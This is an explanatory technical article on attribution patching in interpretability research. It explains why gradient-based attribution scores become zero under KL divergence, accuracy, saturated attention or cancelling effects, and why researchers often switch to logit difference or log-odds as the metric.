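# Attribution When a Metric Has Zero Gradient, and Whether Non-Gradient Methods Are Needed

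## How gradients are used to find the parts of a model that matter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Much of this work begins with attribution, which means scoring each part by how much it contributes to some behaviour, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence. The direct way to score a part is to change it, rerun the network and see what happens. Doing this for every part of a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually estimate the scores from a gradient, which describes how fast an output number responds to tiny changes in each internal number. When the gradient is zero, every part gets an estimated score of zero, including parts the behaviour depends on. Some proposed remedies still use gradients and others don't, and researchers disagree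 about when the more drastic ones are necessary.

### From a prompt to probabilities

A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a collection of components that share one running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which is the starting value of the "residual stream" at that token's position. Each layer takes the current stream as input, computes something from it, and adds the result to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

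Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers make these additions. Attention heads move information between token positions, and the heads in a layer work in parallel. An MLP layer transforms each position separately, using units called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Every head adds its own output to the stream, so researchers can ask how much a single head contributes. They can also ask about a single connection, or edge. The input to any component is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, and an edge is one term in that sum.

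After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix, the "unembedding", which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities p:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, and the ratio p(i)/p(j) equals exp(zᵢ − zⱼ).

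### Two runs and a metric

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, which has become the standard test case. A typical prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right next token is "Mary", because John is the giver. To study how the model gets there, a researcher needs a metric, a single number computed from the output that captures the behaviour. The usual choice for this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the paper, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name over the wrong one. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words could also follow.

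The run on this prompt is the clean run. The researcher also needs a corrupted run, which uses a matched prompt that does not produce the behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". Neither Mary nor John is now the giver, so the model assigns them about equal probability and the logit difference falls to roughly zero.

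The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. *Beyond Patching* (2026) says the two prompts should differ only in the feature under study and should keep the same form, length and tokenisation; otherwise, the differences inside the model reflect incidental noise as well as the feature. The experiment does not detect the parts of the model that handle what the prompts have in common, because they behave much the same in both runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives the examples of recognising English text and recognising that the next word should be a name. Nanda's corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer and turns the logit difference negative, whereas replacing it with "Sally" would only bring the difference to zero.

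### Activation patching

Activation patching combines the two runs. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the output, or activation, of some component. Next comes the clean prompt again, except that when the computation reaches that component, the researcher overwrites its activation with the saved one. The later layers carry on from there as normal. The effect is the change in the metric. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as

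Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

where M is the metric, a is the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, and δ is the difference between its activation in the other run and a. If patching one head takes the logit difference from 3.56 down to 2.56, then Δ for that head is −1.

Patching a component can raise or lower the metric. Wang and colleagues used a variant that patches only the direct path from a head to the logits. Replacing three late heads, which copy the right name to the output, sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing two other late heads raised it, because those heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right name. Researchers therefore often rank components by the absolute size of the effect.

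One can also patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run, and the results can differ. Nanda gives the example of a behaviour that requires both A and B. Breaking either one in the clean run destroys the behaviour, so both look important. Restoring only one in the corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back, so neither looks important. If A or B alone is enough, the pattern reverses. Activation patching therefore gives an exact measurement, but only of one intervention on one pair of prompts.

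Its drawback is that each component needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). For small components in a large model, this can mean millions or billions of passes (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

### Attribution patching

Nanda's proposal was to estimate all of these effects at once. Hold the rest of the computation fixed and treat the metric as a function of one component's activation. Provided the function is smooth, a Taylor series gives its value at the patched activation in terms of its behaviour at the original one:

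M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, a vector holding one slope for each number in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes themselves change. Subtract M(a) from both sides and the left side becomes Δ, the quantity that activation patching measures. Now drop everything on the right beyond the gradient term:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ

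The attribution patching score is a sum over the numbers in the activation. Each term is the change the patch would make to one number, multiplied by the metric's slope with respect to that number before the patch. If the patch would change two numbers by −2 and 1, and the slopes are 0.5 and 0.1, the score is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.1) = −0.9.

Attribution patching saves computation because a single backward pass gives every slope. One forward pass on the clean prompt gives every a, and one on the corrupted prompt gives every δ by subtraction. The backward pass then starts at the metric and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, so it calculates the slopes for later components on the way to those for earlier ones. Training uses the same procedure to adjust a model's weights, but attribution patching keeps the intermediate results. After these three passes, each component's score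 takes only a multiplication and a sum, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of components. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. This needs no further passes. The input to a component v is a sum, so a small change to one term changes the input by the same amount. Every edge entering v therefore has the same gradient, which is the gradient at v's input. The score of an edge from u to v is the change in u's output times that gradient.

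Researchers can take the gradient on the clean run or the corrupted run. Nanda takes it on the corrupted run and patches in clean activations, while Syed et al., Hanna et al., and Kramár et al. take it on the clean run. The choice matters because a gradient describes the metric's slope at only one point, and the same component can have a steep slope in one run and zero slope in the other.

The method's estimates vary in accuracy. In Nanda's experiments on the indirect-object task, they tracked the measured effects well for the outputs of heads, but badly for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream, where a patch changes a lot at once. Syed and colleagues found a weak relation (R² = 0.27) between estimated and measured effects for edges on a Python docstring completion task. But on average across three tasks, ranking edges by the estimate recovered known circuits better than ACDC,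 an automated method that actually patches edges. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. So the estimate can be good enough for most components and very wrong for a few. Kramár and colleagues therefore use it as a filter, scoring everything with little compute and then checking the top candidates in order with real patches.

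### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers usually score single components to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections (edges) that they propose is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a circuit of 26 attention heads for the indirect-object task, largely by hand. Automated methods score all the edges, then either keep those with the largest absolute scores or build the circuit up greedily from the output.

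A proposed circuit then needs a test. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run. If the circuit really does the work, the metric should hardly move. Let m be the metric in this hybrid run, b the full model's metric on the clean prompt, and b′ its metric on the corrupted prompt. Then

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

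A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's metric, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. With b = 3.56 and b′ = 0, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.2 has a faithfulness of about 0.9. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out heads that lower the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

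Any single circuit size is somewhat arbitrary. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes faithfulness for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the model to all of it. One of its two summary scores is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which also penalises faithfulness above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a community competition that used the same benchmark.

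Faithfulness scores also depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three unrelated names, while Hanna and colleagues used activations from the matched corrupted prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that seemingly minor changes of this kind can greatly change the same circuit's score, so comparisons between methods are reliable only under a common procedure. Still, the faithfulness test uses no gradients, so it can expose a bad circuit even when the gradient-based scores used to find it did not indicate a problem.

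### What a zero gradient does to the score

The attribution patching score is the activation difference times the gradient. If the gradient is zero, the score is zero however large the activation difference, so a head whose replacement would eliminate the whole logit difference gets the same score as a head that does nothing. Syed and colleagues state that the method will not work when the metric's gradient is the zero vector. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a gradient close to zero causes a similar problem, because the score is small regardless of how much the activation matters.

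The number of components a zero gradient affects depends on where it arises. The backward pass starts with the gradient of the metric with respect to the logits and multiplies it by the derivative of each earlier step, so if that gradient is zero for every logit, every component in the model scores zero. A zero derivative deeper in the network removes only the part of the gradient that passes through that point.

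Checking the top-scoring components with real patches does not fix this. Nanda observes that a false negative is worse than a false positive in this kind of search, because real patching soon rules out an unimportant component that scored high, whereas an important component that scored zero never gets tested. If every component scores zero, the scores give no basis for choosing which to patch first.

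The patch itself can still have an effect when the gradient is zero, because the gradient describes an infinitesimal step away from a and the patch takes a finite one. Hanna and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that is flat at the clean activation but changes height on the way to the corrupted one, so Δ is nonzero even though the slope at the starting point is zero.

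## Which metrics have zero gradient, and where the zero comes from

Researchers use "zero gradient" for several different problems. Syed and colleagues use it for KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Hanna and colleagues use it both for KL divergence and for a curve that is flat at the clean activation, which *Beyond Patching* calls saturation. In *SAGE*, a framework for evaluating tools that split activations into features, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) warn of zero gradients with logit difference as the metric, although its gradient at the logits is never zero. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

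The chain rule helps to separate them. Write z for the logits, M for the metric and a for one number in a component's activation. The slope that attribution patching uses is

∂M/∂a = Σₖ (∂M/∂zₖ) · (∂zₖ/∂a)

The first factor depends on the metric and the second on the network. The first is zero for every logit when the metric is at its minimum or is a step function. Otherwise, a zero score has to come from the network. Either some step between the component and the logits has zero slope, or the component affects the metric along several routes whose slopes cancel.

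Some zeros are correct, because the component plays no part in the behaviour. The difficulty is with components that do matter.

### A two-component example

Suppose a model has only two possible output tokens, one right and one wrong, and two components whose outputs are the numbers a and b. The gap between the right logit and the wrong one is

gap = a + b − 1

On the clean run a = b = 1.5, so the gap is 2 and the right token has a probability of 0.881. On the corrupted run both outputs are 0, the gap is −1, and the model gives the wrong token the higher probability. Patching a alone sets it to 0 and leaves b at 1.5, which lowers the gap to 0.5 and the probability of the right token to 0.622. Patching b alone has the same effect because the two components contribute equally.

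The logit difference, which is the gap itself, falls by 1.5. The KL divergence from the clean output rises from 0 to 0.168. Accuracy, which is 1 when the right token has the higher logit and 0 otherwise, stays at 1.

On the clean run, the logit difference has a slope of 1 with respect to a, so attribution patching estimates a change of −1.5 × 1 = −1.5, which is exact. The other two metrics have a slope of zero, so both estimates are 0. This is wrong for KL divergence but right for accuracy, because patching a alone leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy falls only if both components are patched together, which takes the gap to −1. A researcher who measured each component separately with a real patch, without using gradients, would still conclude from accuracy that neither matters.

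### The metric is at its minimum

Let p be the model's output distribution on the clean run and q its distribution after a patch. The KL divergence of q from p is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) )

The KL divergence between the clean and patched output distributions is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. They are equal before any patch, so the clean run is a minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient. Syed and colleagues give this argument and use task-specific metrics instead.

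The gradient can also be worked out directly. The softmax formula gives ln q(i) = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z now stands for the logits after the patch. Substituting this into the definition, and using the fact that the probabilities p(i) add up to 1, gives

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i) − Σᵢ p(i) zᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiate with respect to one logit, zₖ. The first term does not contain z and drops out. The second contributes −p(k). The third contributes exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is q(k). So

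∂KL/∂zₖ = q(k) − p(k)

On the clean run q = p, so the gradient is zero at every logit and every component scores zero. Swapping the two distributions to get KL(q‖p) gives the same result, since that version also has its minimum where q = p.

The gradient is zero only at the run that supplies the reference distribution. In the two-component example, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to the gap is q − p for the right token. It is 0 at the clean gap of 2, −0.26 at a gap of 0.5 and −0.61 at the corrupted gap of −1. The usual procedure evaluates the gradient at the one point where it is zero. Remedies that average gradients along a path rely on the slope being nonzero elsewhere, and those that use second derivatives rely on the curvature being nonzero at the minimum.

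Researchers still have good reasons to want this metric. Hanna and colleagues note that the paper introducing the automated method ACDC recommended KL divergence because it applies to any task. It compares whole distributions, so researchers don't have to choose a wrong answer to compare with the right one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses KL divergence as its loss, comparing a model containing a trained adapter (a small set of added weights) with the same model after scaling down the adapter's contributions. The loss is zero at full scale. The paper averages gradients over seven steps.

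Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found the same obstacle when scoring the words of a prompt instead of a model's internal parts. They wanted to know which words most affect the whole predicted distribution, and observe that any first-order attribution of a change in the distribution is "identically zero". This applies not only to KL divergence but to any smooth measure of distance from the clean output, including the squared change in the logit difference, because all such measures have their minimum at the clean run. Squaring a metric's change before differentiating therefore gives a zero gradient there, even if the metric's own gradient is nonzero. Syed and colleagues, who care only about the size of an effect, avoid this by differentiating the metric first and taking the absolute value afterwards.

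Other metrics, unlike logit difference, approach a limit without reaching it. The log-probability of the right token can't exceed 0. Its slope with respect to the right logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token, so the slope shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For the probability, the slope is p(1 − p), which is small when p is close to either 0 or 1. In the two-component example, patching component a lowers the log-probability by 0.347, while the gradient estimate is 0.179. If the clean logit gap were 10 instead of 2, the slope would be about 0.00005 and the estimate would be close to zero.

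Something similar can happen when the metric is a trained model's loss. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used attribution patching to predict how much the loss would change after replacing each component's output with its average. In five small transformers trained on a bracket-matching task, the correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three. In Pythia-70m, an open language model, the correlation was 0.05 and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small.

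McCann's explanation is that gradients are small and noisy near the minimum that training reaches. But training brings the gradient with respect to the *weights* towards zero, while attribution patching uses the gradient with respect to *activations*. The two are connected when a researcher averages scores over many texts. Suppose a component's output is Wh, where W is a weight matrix and h is its input vector. The estimated effect of setting this output to zero is minus the gradient with respect to the output times Wh. Averaged over the training data, this equals minus the sum of each weight times the loss's gradient with respect to that weight, and those gradients are all zero at a minimum. Scores on individual texts can be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel in the average. Kramár and colleagues reduce this kind of cancellation by taking the absolute value for each prompt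 pair before averaging.

Another problem is that the bracket-matching models are almost always right, so their log-probabilities are near the limit on nearly every input. The Pythia result is weaker evidence than its correlation suggests because it covers only six blocks of one model, and because first-order estimates are often inaccurate for changes as large as replacing a whole block.

### The metric is a step function

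Accuracy on one prompt, plotted against the logit gap, is flat at 0, jumps to 1 where the gap is zero, and stays there. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Top-k membership, which records whether the right token is among the k highest logits, has the same shape, but the jump is in a different place.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the zero gradient. Accuracy over 1,000 prompts still changes in steps of 0.001, and an infinitesimal change to an activation moves no prompt across its threshold unless that prompt is already exactly on it.

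Researchers often score long answers by asking a second model, the judge, a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer is a refusal. Two steps in this process are discrete. The judge's reply is a step function of its own logits, and the text it reads was produced by the model under study picking one token at a time. A tiny change to that model's logits normally leaves every picked token the same. So even if the judge returned a smooth score, ordinary backpropagation could not carry a gradient from that score through the picked tokens to the logits behind them.

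Step functions such as accuracy lose more information than KL divergence does. KL divergence has zero slope at a single point, where some of its second derivatives are nonzero. Accuracy's derivatives of every order are zero at almost every point, so taking its gradient in the corrupted run, or anywhere between the runs, gives zero again unless the point lies exactly on the jump.

The position of the threshold also affects the result of activation patching. In the two-component example, the clean gap is 2 and neither patch alone changes the answer. If the −1 in the formula is replaced with −2, the clean gap becomes 1. Patching either a or b alone then takes the gap to −0.5 and accuracy from 1 to 0, even though each component contributes exactly as much to the gap as before. The gradient estimate is zero in both versions, which agrees with activation patching in the first but misses the entire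 effect in the second.

In practice, researchers tend to notice a zero gradient sooner when it comes from a step function than when it comes from a minimum. PyTorch attaches no gradient to the operation that picks the highest logit, so asking for the gradient of accuracy usually fails with an error. KL divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, and PyTorch computes its gradient there without an error. Rounding may turn the exact zeros into tiny nonzero numbers, which can be sorted into a meaningless ranking.

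### The path to the metric is flat

The metric can have a nonzero gradient at the logits that disappears before it reaches the component. Attention is the best-studied case. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can copy from. The dot product of the query and a key gives that position's attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values.

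Take a head that attends to only two positions. The weight on the first depends on the gap between the two scores:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−score gap))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Suppose the score gap is 6 on the clean run and patching a key changes it to −6. The weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995, so the head switches almost completely from one position to the other. The slope of the curve at 6 is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025. Multiplying this slope by the change of 12 in the score gap gives an estimated drop of only 0.03. If moving all the weight from the first position to the second would lower the logit difference by 3, the patch lowers it by 2.99, but the estimated drop is only 0.09.

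The curve is as flat at −6 as at 6, so taking the gradient in the corrupted run would give the same poor estimate. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found this pattern for an edge in a language model performing the indirect-object task. Along a straight line between the clean and corrupted activations, the gradient stayed close to zero over the first fifth and the last fifth. Their metric was a difference between two logits or two probabilities, not KL divergence, so the flatness at the clean end did not come from the metric being at its minimum.

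A head usually attends to more than two positions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope for the general case. Let sⱼ be the attention score for position j, wⱼ the resulting weight, and rⱼ the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. Raising sⱼ increases wⱼ at a rate of wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) and lowers every other weight wₖ at a rate of wⱼwₖ. Because the weights add up to 1, these terms combine into

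∂M/∂sⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ wₖ (rⱼ − rₖ)

If position j has nearly all the weight, every wₖ in the sum is close to zero. If it has almost none, the factor wⱼ in front is close to zero. The slope is small in both cases, however much the metric depends on the position. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025), a paper from a different field, proposes a modified attention function for the same reason, since the ordinary one tends to have vanishing gradients when a weight nears 0 or 1.

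Queries and keys can lose their scores this way because they feed into the softmax, as can earlier components that matter because they determine where the head attends. The gradient reaches the value vectors without passing through the softmax, so a head that copies useful information can still score highly. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated with measured effects in Pythia-12B and found many serious underestimates, especially among queries and keys. Patching many of those queries and keys changed the attention weights substantially, as one would expect if saturation were the cause. Their correction recomputes the attention weights instead of relying on the softmax's gradient.

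MLP neurons can also have zero gradient. A ReLU activation function outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 on the clean run and 2 on the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted input raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. In the opposite direction, the slope is 1 and the estimated change is −3, while the true change is −2. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, whose slope for clearly negative inputs is small but not exactly zero (about −0.01 for an input of −3). Kramár and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scoring a neuron's output instead of its input, so the approximation doesn't include the neuron's own activation function. Estimates for earlier components that act through the neuron still depend on that function's slope.

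The flat step need not be next to the component. Zhang and Wang measured how sharply the metric's slope changes as an MLP neuron's input changes, and compared this with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the activation function's, depending on the model, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of attribution patching's error came from the layers after the component. For example, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its measured effect on the indirect-object task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Their metric was log-probability, and they counted the final softmax as part of the later computation, so some of the curvature may come from the metric rather than the network.

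### Effects cancel

A component in a transformer can affect the logits along many routes. Its output reaches them directly through the residual stream (the direct effect) and also changes what later heads and MLP layers compute (the indirect effects). The backward pass sums the slopes along all these routes, and the sum can be close to zero even when none of the individual slopes is.

Kramár and colleagues describe how this leads to a false zero. Suppose a component's direct effect on the metric is +5.35 and its indirect effect is −4.35, so that patching it changes the metric by 1. The direct effect is usually simple to estimate, but the indirect effect passes through more nonlinear steps, so its estimate has a larger error. If the gradient overstates its size by 23%, the total estimate becomes 5.35 − 5.35 = 0. When the two effects are larger but still sum to 1, a smaller relative error is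 enough. For effects of 12.2 and −11.2, it is 9%.

The ratios in these illustrations come from Kramár and colleagues, who examined the three most serious underestimates that their correction for cancellation had repaired among neurons in Pythia-12B. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect effects must be cancelling much of the direct one. Two of the ratios were 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 for neurons that have a direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this ratio cannot show whether opposing indirect routes caused its underestimate, although they could have.

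This near-cancellation depends on the exact numbers, so a component that disappears on one prompt pair will often reappear on another. Kramár and colleagues correct for it by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradients removed at a time, and they found that this correction helped less when they averaged over a set of prompts.

A different kind of cancellation occurs inside attention, where real patches can also give zero. Each term in the formula for the slope of an attention score contains rⱼ − rₖ, the difference between what two positions contribute to the metric. If the two positions hold the same information, that difference is zero. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, which give an output of 1. Suppressing the first score makes the softmax move its weight to the second position, which has the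 same value, so the output is still 1. Suppressing the second score alone has no effect either. Only suppressing both moves the weight to the third position and changes the output to 0.

They call this attention self-repair and report that it occurred across all the inputs and language models they tested. In a real model the redundant positions are rarely identical, so the slope becomes small but not zero. Whereas the gradient makes an estimation error in the cancellation that Kramár and colleagues describe, here it correctly predicts that changing one score does almost nothing. Activation patching on one score at a time would give the same result, just as it does for accuracy in the two-component example. A researcher who considers the scores important is asking about their joint effect, and measuring it requires changing the scores together or using a method designed to approximate doing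 so.

Layer normalisation causes a milder version of this problem. Transformers apply it before each head, each MLP layer and the final unembedding, to divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. When a patch removes one component's contribution, the stream usually shrinks, so the division enlarges the other components' contributions. Ordinary gradients include this compensation, and Edin and colleagues argue that this makes them underestimate the component's effect. Whether this is an error depends on whether the researcher wants the effect before or after the rest of the model has adjusted.

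### Why logit difference is not the cause

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the logits is +1 for the right answer, −1 for the wrong answer, and 0 for all others. These values are the same on every prompt and at every level of confidence. The backward pass therefore always starts with a nonzero signal, so if a component that matters scores zero under logit difference, either the path from it to the logits is flat or its effects cancel.

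In *SAGE*, Venhoff and colleagues warn that attribution patching "can face issues with zero gradients" and explain that the metric may not change linearly with an activation. This nonlinearity lies between the activation and the logits, since their metric, logit difference, is exactly linear in the logits. Nonlinearity does not by itself imply a zero gradient, and it can make an estimate too large as well as too small. Syed and colleagues also used logit difference in the docstring task, where the line of best fit implied that attribution patching overstated effects by a factor of about two. For the largest outliers, the metric changed quickly near the clean activation and then levelled off.

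Later work confirms that a linear metric does not make the estimates accurate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang and colleagues used logit difference on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and still found errors large enough to justify correcting them with real patches. Kramár and colleagues say only that logit difference "might favor" attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits. They used log-probability for their main results.

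Computing the metric's gradient at the logits, before looking at any component, shows which kind of zero one has. If that gradient is zero everywhere, the metric is responsible, and changing how attention or neurons are treated will not help. Otherwise, the problem is somewhere in the network. Under logit difference, components close to the output normally receive a nonzero gradient, so if every component in the model scores exactly zero, a bug is more likely than saturation.

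The table shows which causes of zero gradient apply to each metric. The last two columns give the effect of patching a in the two-component example and the first-order estimate of that effect.

| Metric | At its minimum on the clean run? | Step function? | Can a flat path or cancellation cause a zero? | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | No | No | Yes | −1.5 | −1.5 |
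| Log-probability of the right token | No, but its slope shrinks as the probability nears 1 | No | Yes | −0.347 | −0.179 |
| Probability of the right token | No, but its slope shrinks as the probability nears 0 or 1 | No | Yes | −0.258 | −0.157 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | Yes | No | Already zero at the logits | +0.168 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Not relevant | Yes | Already zero at the logits | 0 | 0 |
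| Top-k membership or a judge's verdict | Not relevant | Yes | Already zero at the logits | Depends on the threshold | 0 |

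## The case for choosing a different metric

The simplest response to a zero gradient is to differentiate a different metric. Logit difference always has a nonzero gradient with respect to the logits, unlike accuracy or KL divergence on the clean run. Researchers who switch to it can still run attribution patching with the same three passes. On this view, the gradient method is sound and the zeros come from an unsuitable metric.

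### Attribution patching with task-specific metrics

Instead of KL divergence, Syed and colleagues used the metric that earlier researchers had chosen for each task. This was logit difference for indirect-object identification and for the docstring task, in which a small model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and the metric was the total probability of later years minus that of the other years.

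Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with ACDC, which patches edges one by one and deletes those that barely affect the metric. ACDC needs no gradient, so they could run it with KL divergence as well as with the task metrics. They tested how well each method recovered the edges of circuits that other researchers had already worked out, largely by hand, for three tasks. For every possible cut-off, they plotted the share of the circuit's edges that a method found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. Attribution patching had the largest area on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did on the third.

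So changing the metric was enough to make a gradient method competitive with one that runs real patches, but it did not make the individual scores accurate. On the docstring task, the estimates tracked the measured effects only weakly and were typically about twice as large. The worst estimates were all for edges that start at the model's embeddings, the vectors it first assigns to tokens and positions.

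Recovering a circuit is easier than estimating effects, because the circuit's edges only have to rank above the rest. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues point out that the known circuits are imperfect, so a method can be penalized for finding an edge that the original researchers missed.

### Why logit difference and not probability

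Some arguments for logit difference don't involve gradients. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and logit difference is a linear function of it apart from the final rescaling. A head that always writes the same vector therefore adds roughly the same amount to the logit difference regardless of what the other components write, but its effect on the probability depends on the existing logit difference. With two possible tokens, raising the logit difference by 2 takes the probability of the correct token from 0.27 to 0.73 if the difference starts at −1, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 if it starts at 5.

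The two-component example shows the same thing. Patching a corrupted *a* into the clean run lowers the gap by 1.5, and patching a clean *a* into the corrupted run raises it by 1.5. The first patch lowers the log-probability of the right token by 0.35, and the second raises it by 0.84. Judged by accuracy, neither component seems to matter when its corrupted version is patched into the clean run, yet patching either clean component alone into the corrupted run restores the right answer.

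Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of metric matters. They patched clean activations into corrupted runs and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. The table shows how many heads each metric detected when the corrupted prompt swapped key words for similar ones. For the docstring task, the table counts each head separately at each token position.

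| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, second "John" replaced by "Mary" | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Indirect object, both names in the first clause replaced | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Greater-than | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Docstring | 7 | 2 | 3 |

A longer list of detected heads isn't always better. Earlier studies of the greater-than task had found only four of the five heads that logit difference detected. On the indirect-object task, though, every detected head belonged to the known circuit, so the shorter lists left out real members.

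Zhang and Nanda traced one of these misses to the fact that a probability can't fall below zero. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" lowers the average probability of the original right answer to 0.03, so no head can have an effect more negative than −0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, and one of the two late heads that suppress the right answer went undetected with a score of −0.022. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the probability was only 0.0005 before patching, and both heads went undetected, although logit difference could still detect them.

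The metric can also change a conclusion about where a computation happens. According to an influential hypothesis, models retrieve facts in MLP layers at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and compared the total effect at that token with the total at the middle tokens of the subject. For the same patches, the ratio was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with logit difference.

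They also argue that logit difference lets the researcher control which effects are measured. A head that raises the logits of all names equally would help the model predict "Mary" but not distinguish Mary from John. Logit difference excludes this effect, whereas probability and log-probability may include it. They recommend logit difference, advise against probability, and call KL divergence reasonable. Since these experiments used only real patches, the advice applies equally to researchers who never take a gradient.

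### What the substitution costs

Logit difference requires a right answer and a wrong one, and it ignores every other token, so it can miss much of the difference between a circuit and the full model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports that a hand-built circuit for the indirect-object task had a logit difference of 3.24, which looks fairly close to the full model's 4.11, but its KL divergence from the full model was 0.44. If only two tokens were possible, that drop in logit difference would produce a KL divergence of less than 0.01, so most of the divergence probably comes from the probabilities of other tokens.

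The logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. In a corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer, so damage that makes its output more uniform raises the difference and looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately helps to detect this.

Many tasks have no natural wrong answer. The log-odds of the right answer, ln[p / (1 − p)], are a way around this. In terms of the logits z,

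log-odds = z(right) − ln Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over every other token j

The slope of the log-odds is 1 at the right answer's logit, and the slopes at all the other logits add up to −1, with the largest shares at the most probable tokens. With only two tokens, the log-odds are exactly the logit difference. The gradient at the logits is never zero, and the researcher has to name only the right answer. If several answers are acceptable, p can be their combined probability, as long as the researcher can list them. The log-odds provide less of the control that Zhang and Nanda value, because a head that favours names in general also raises the log-odds of "Mary".

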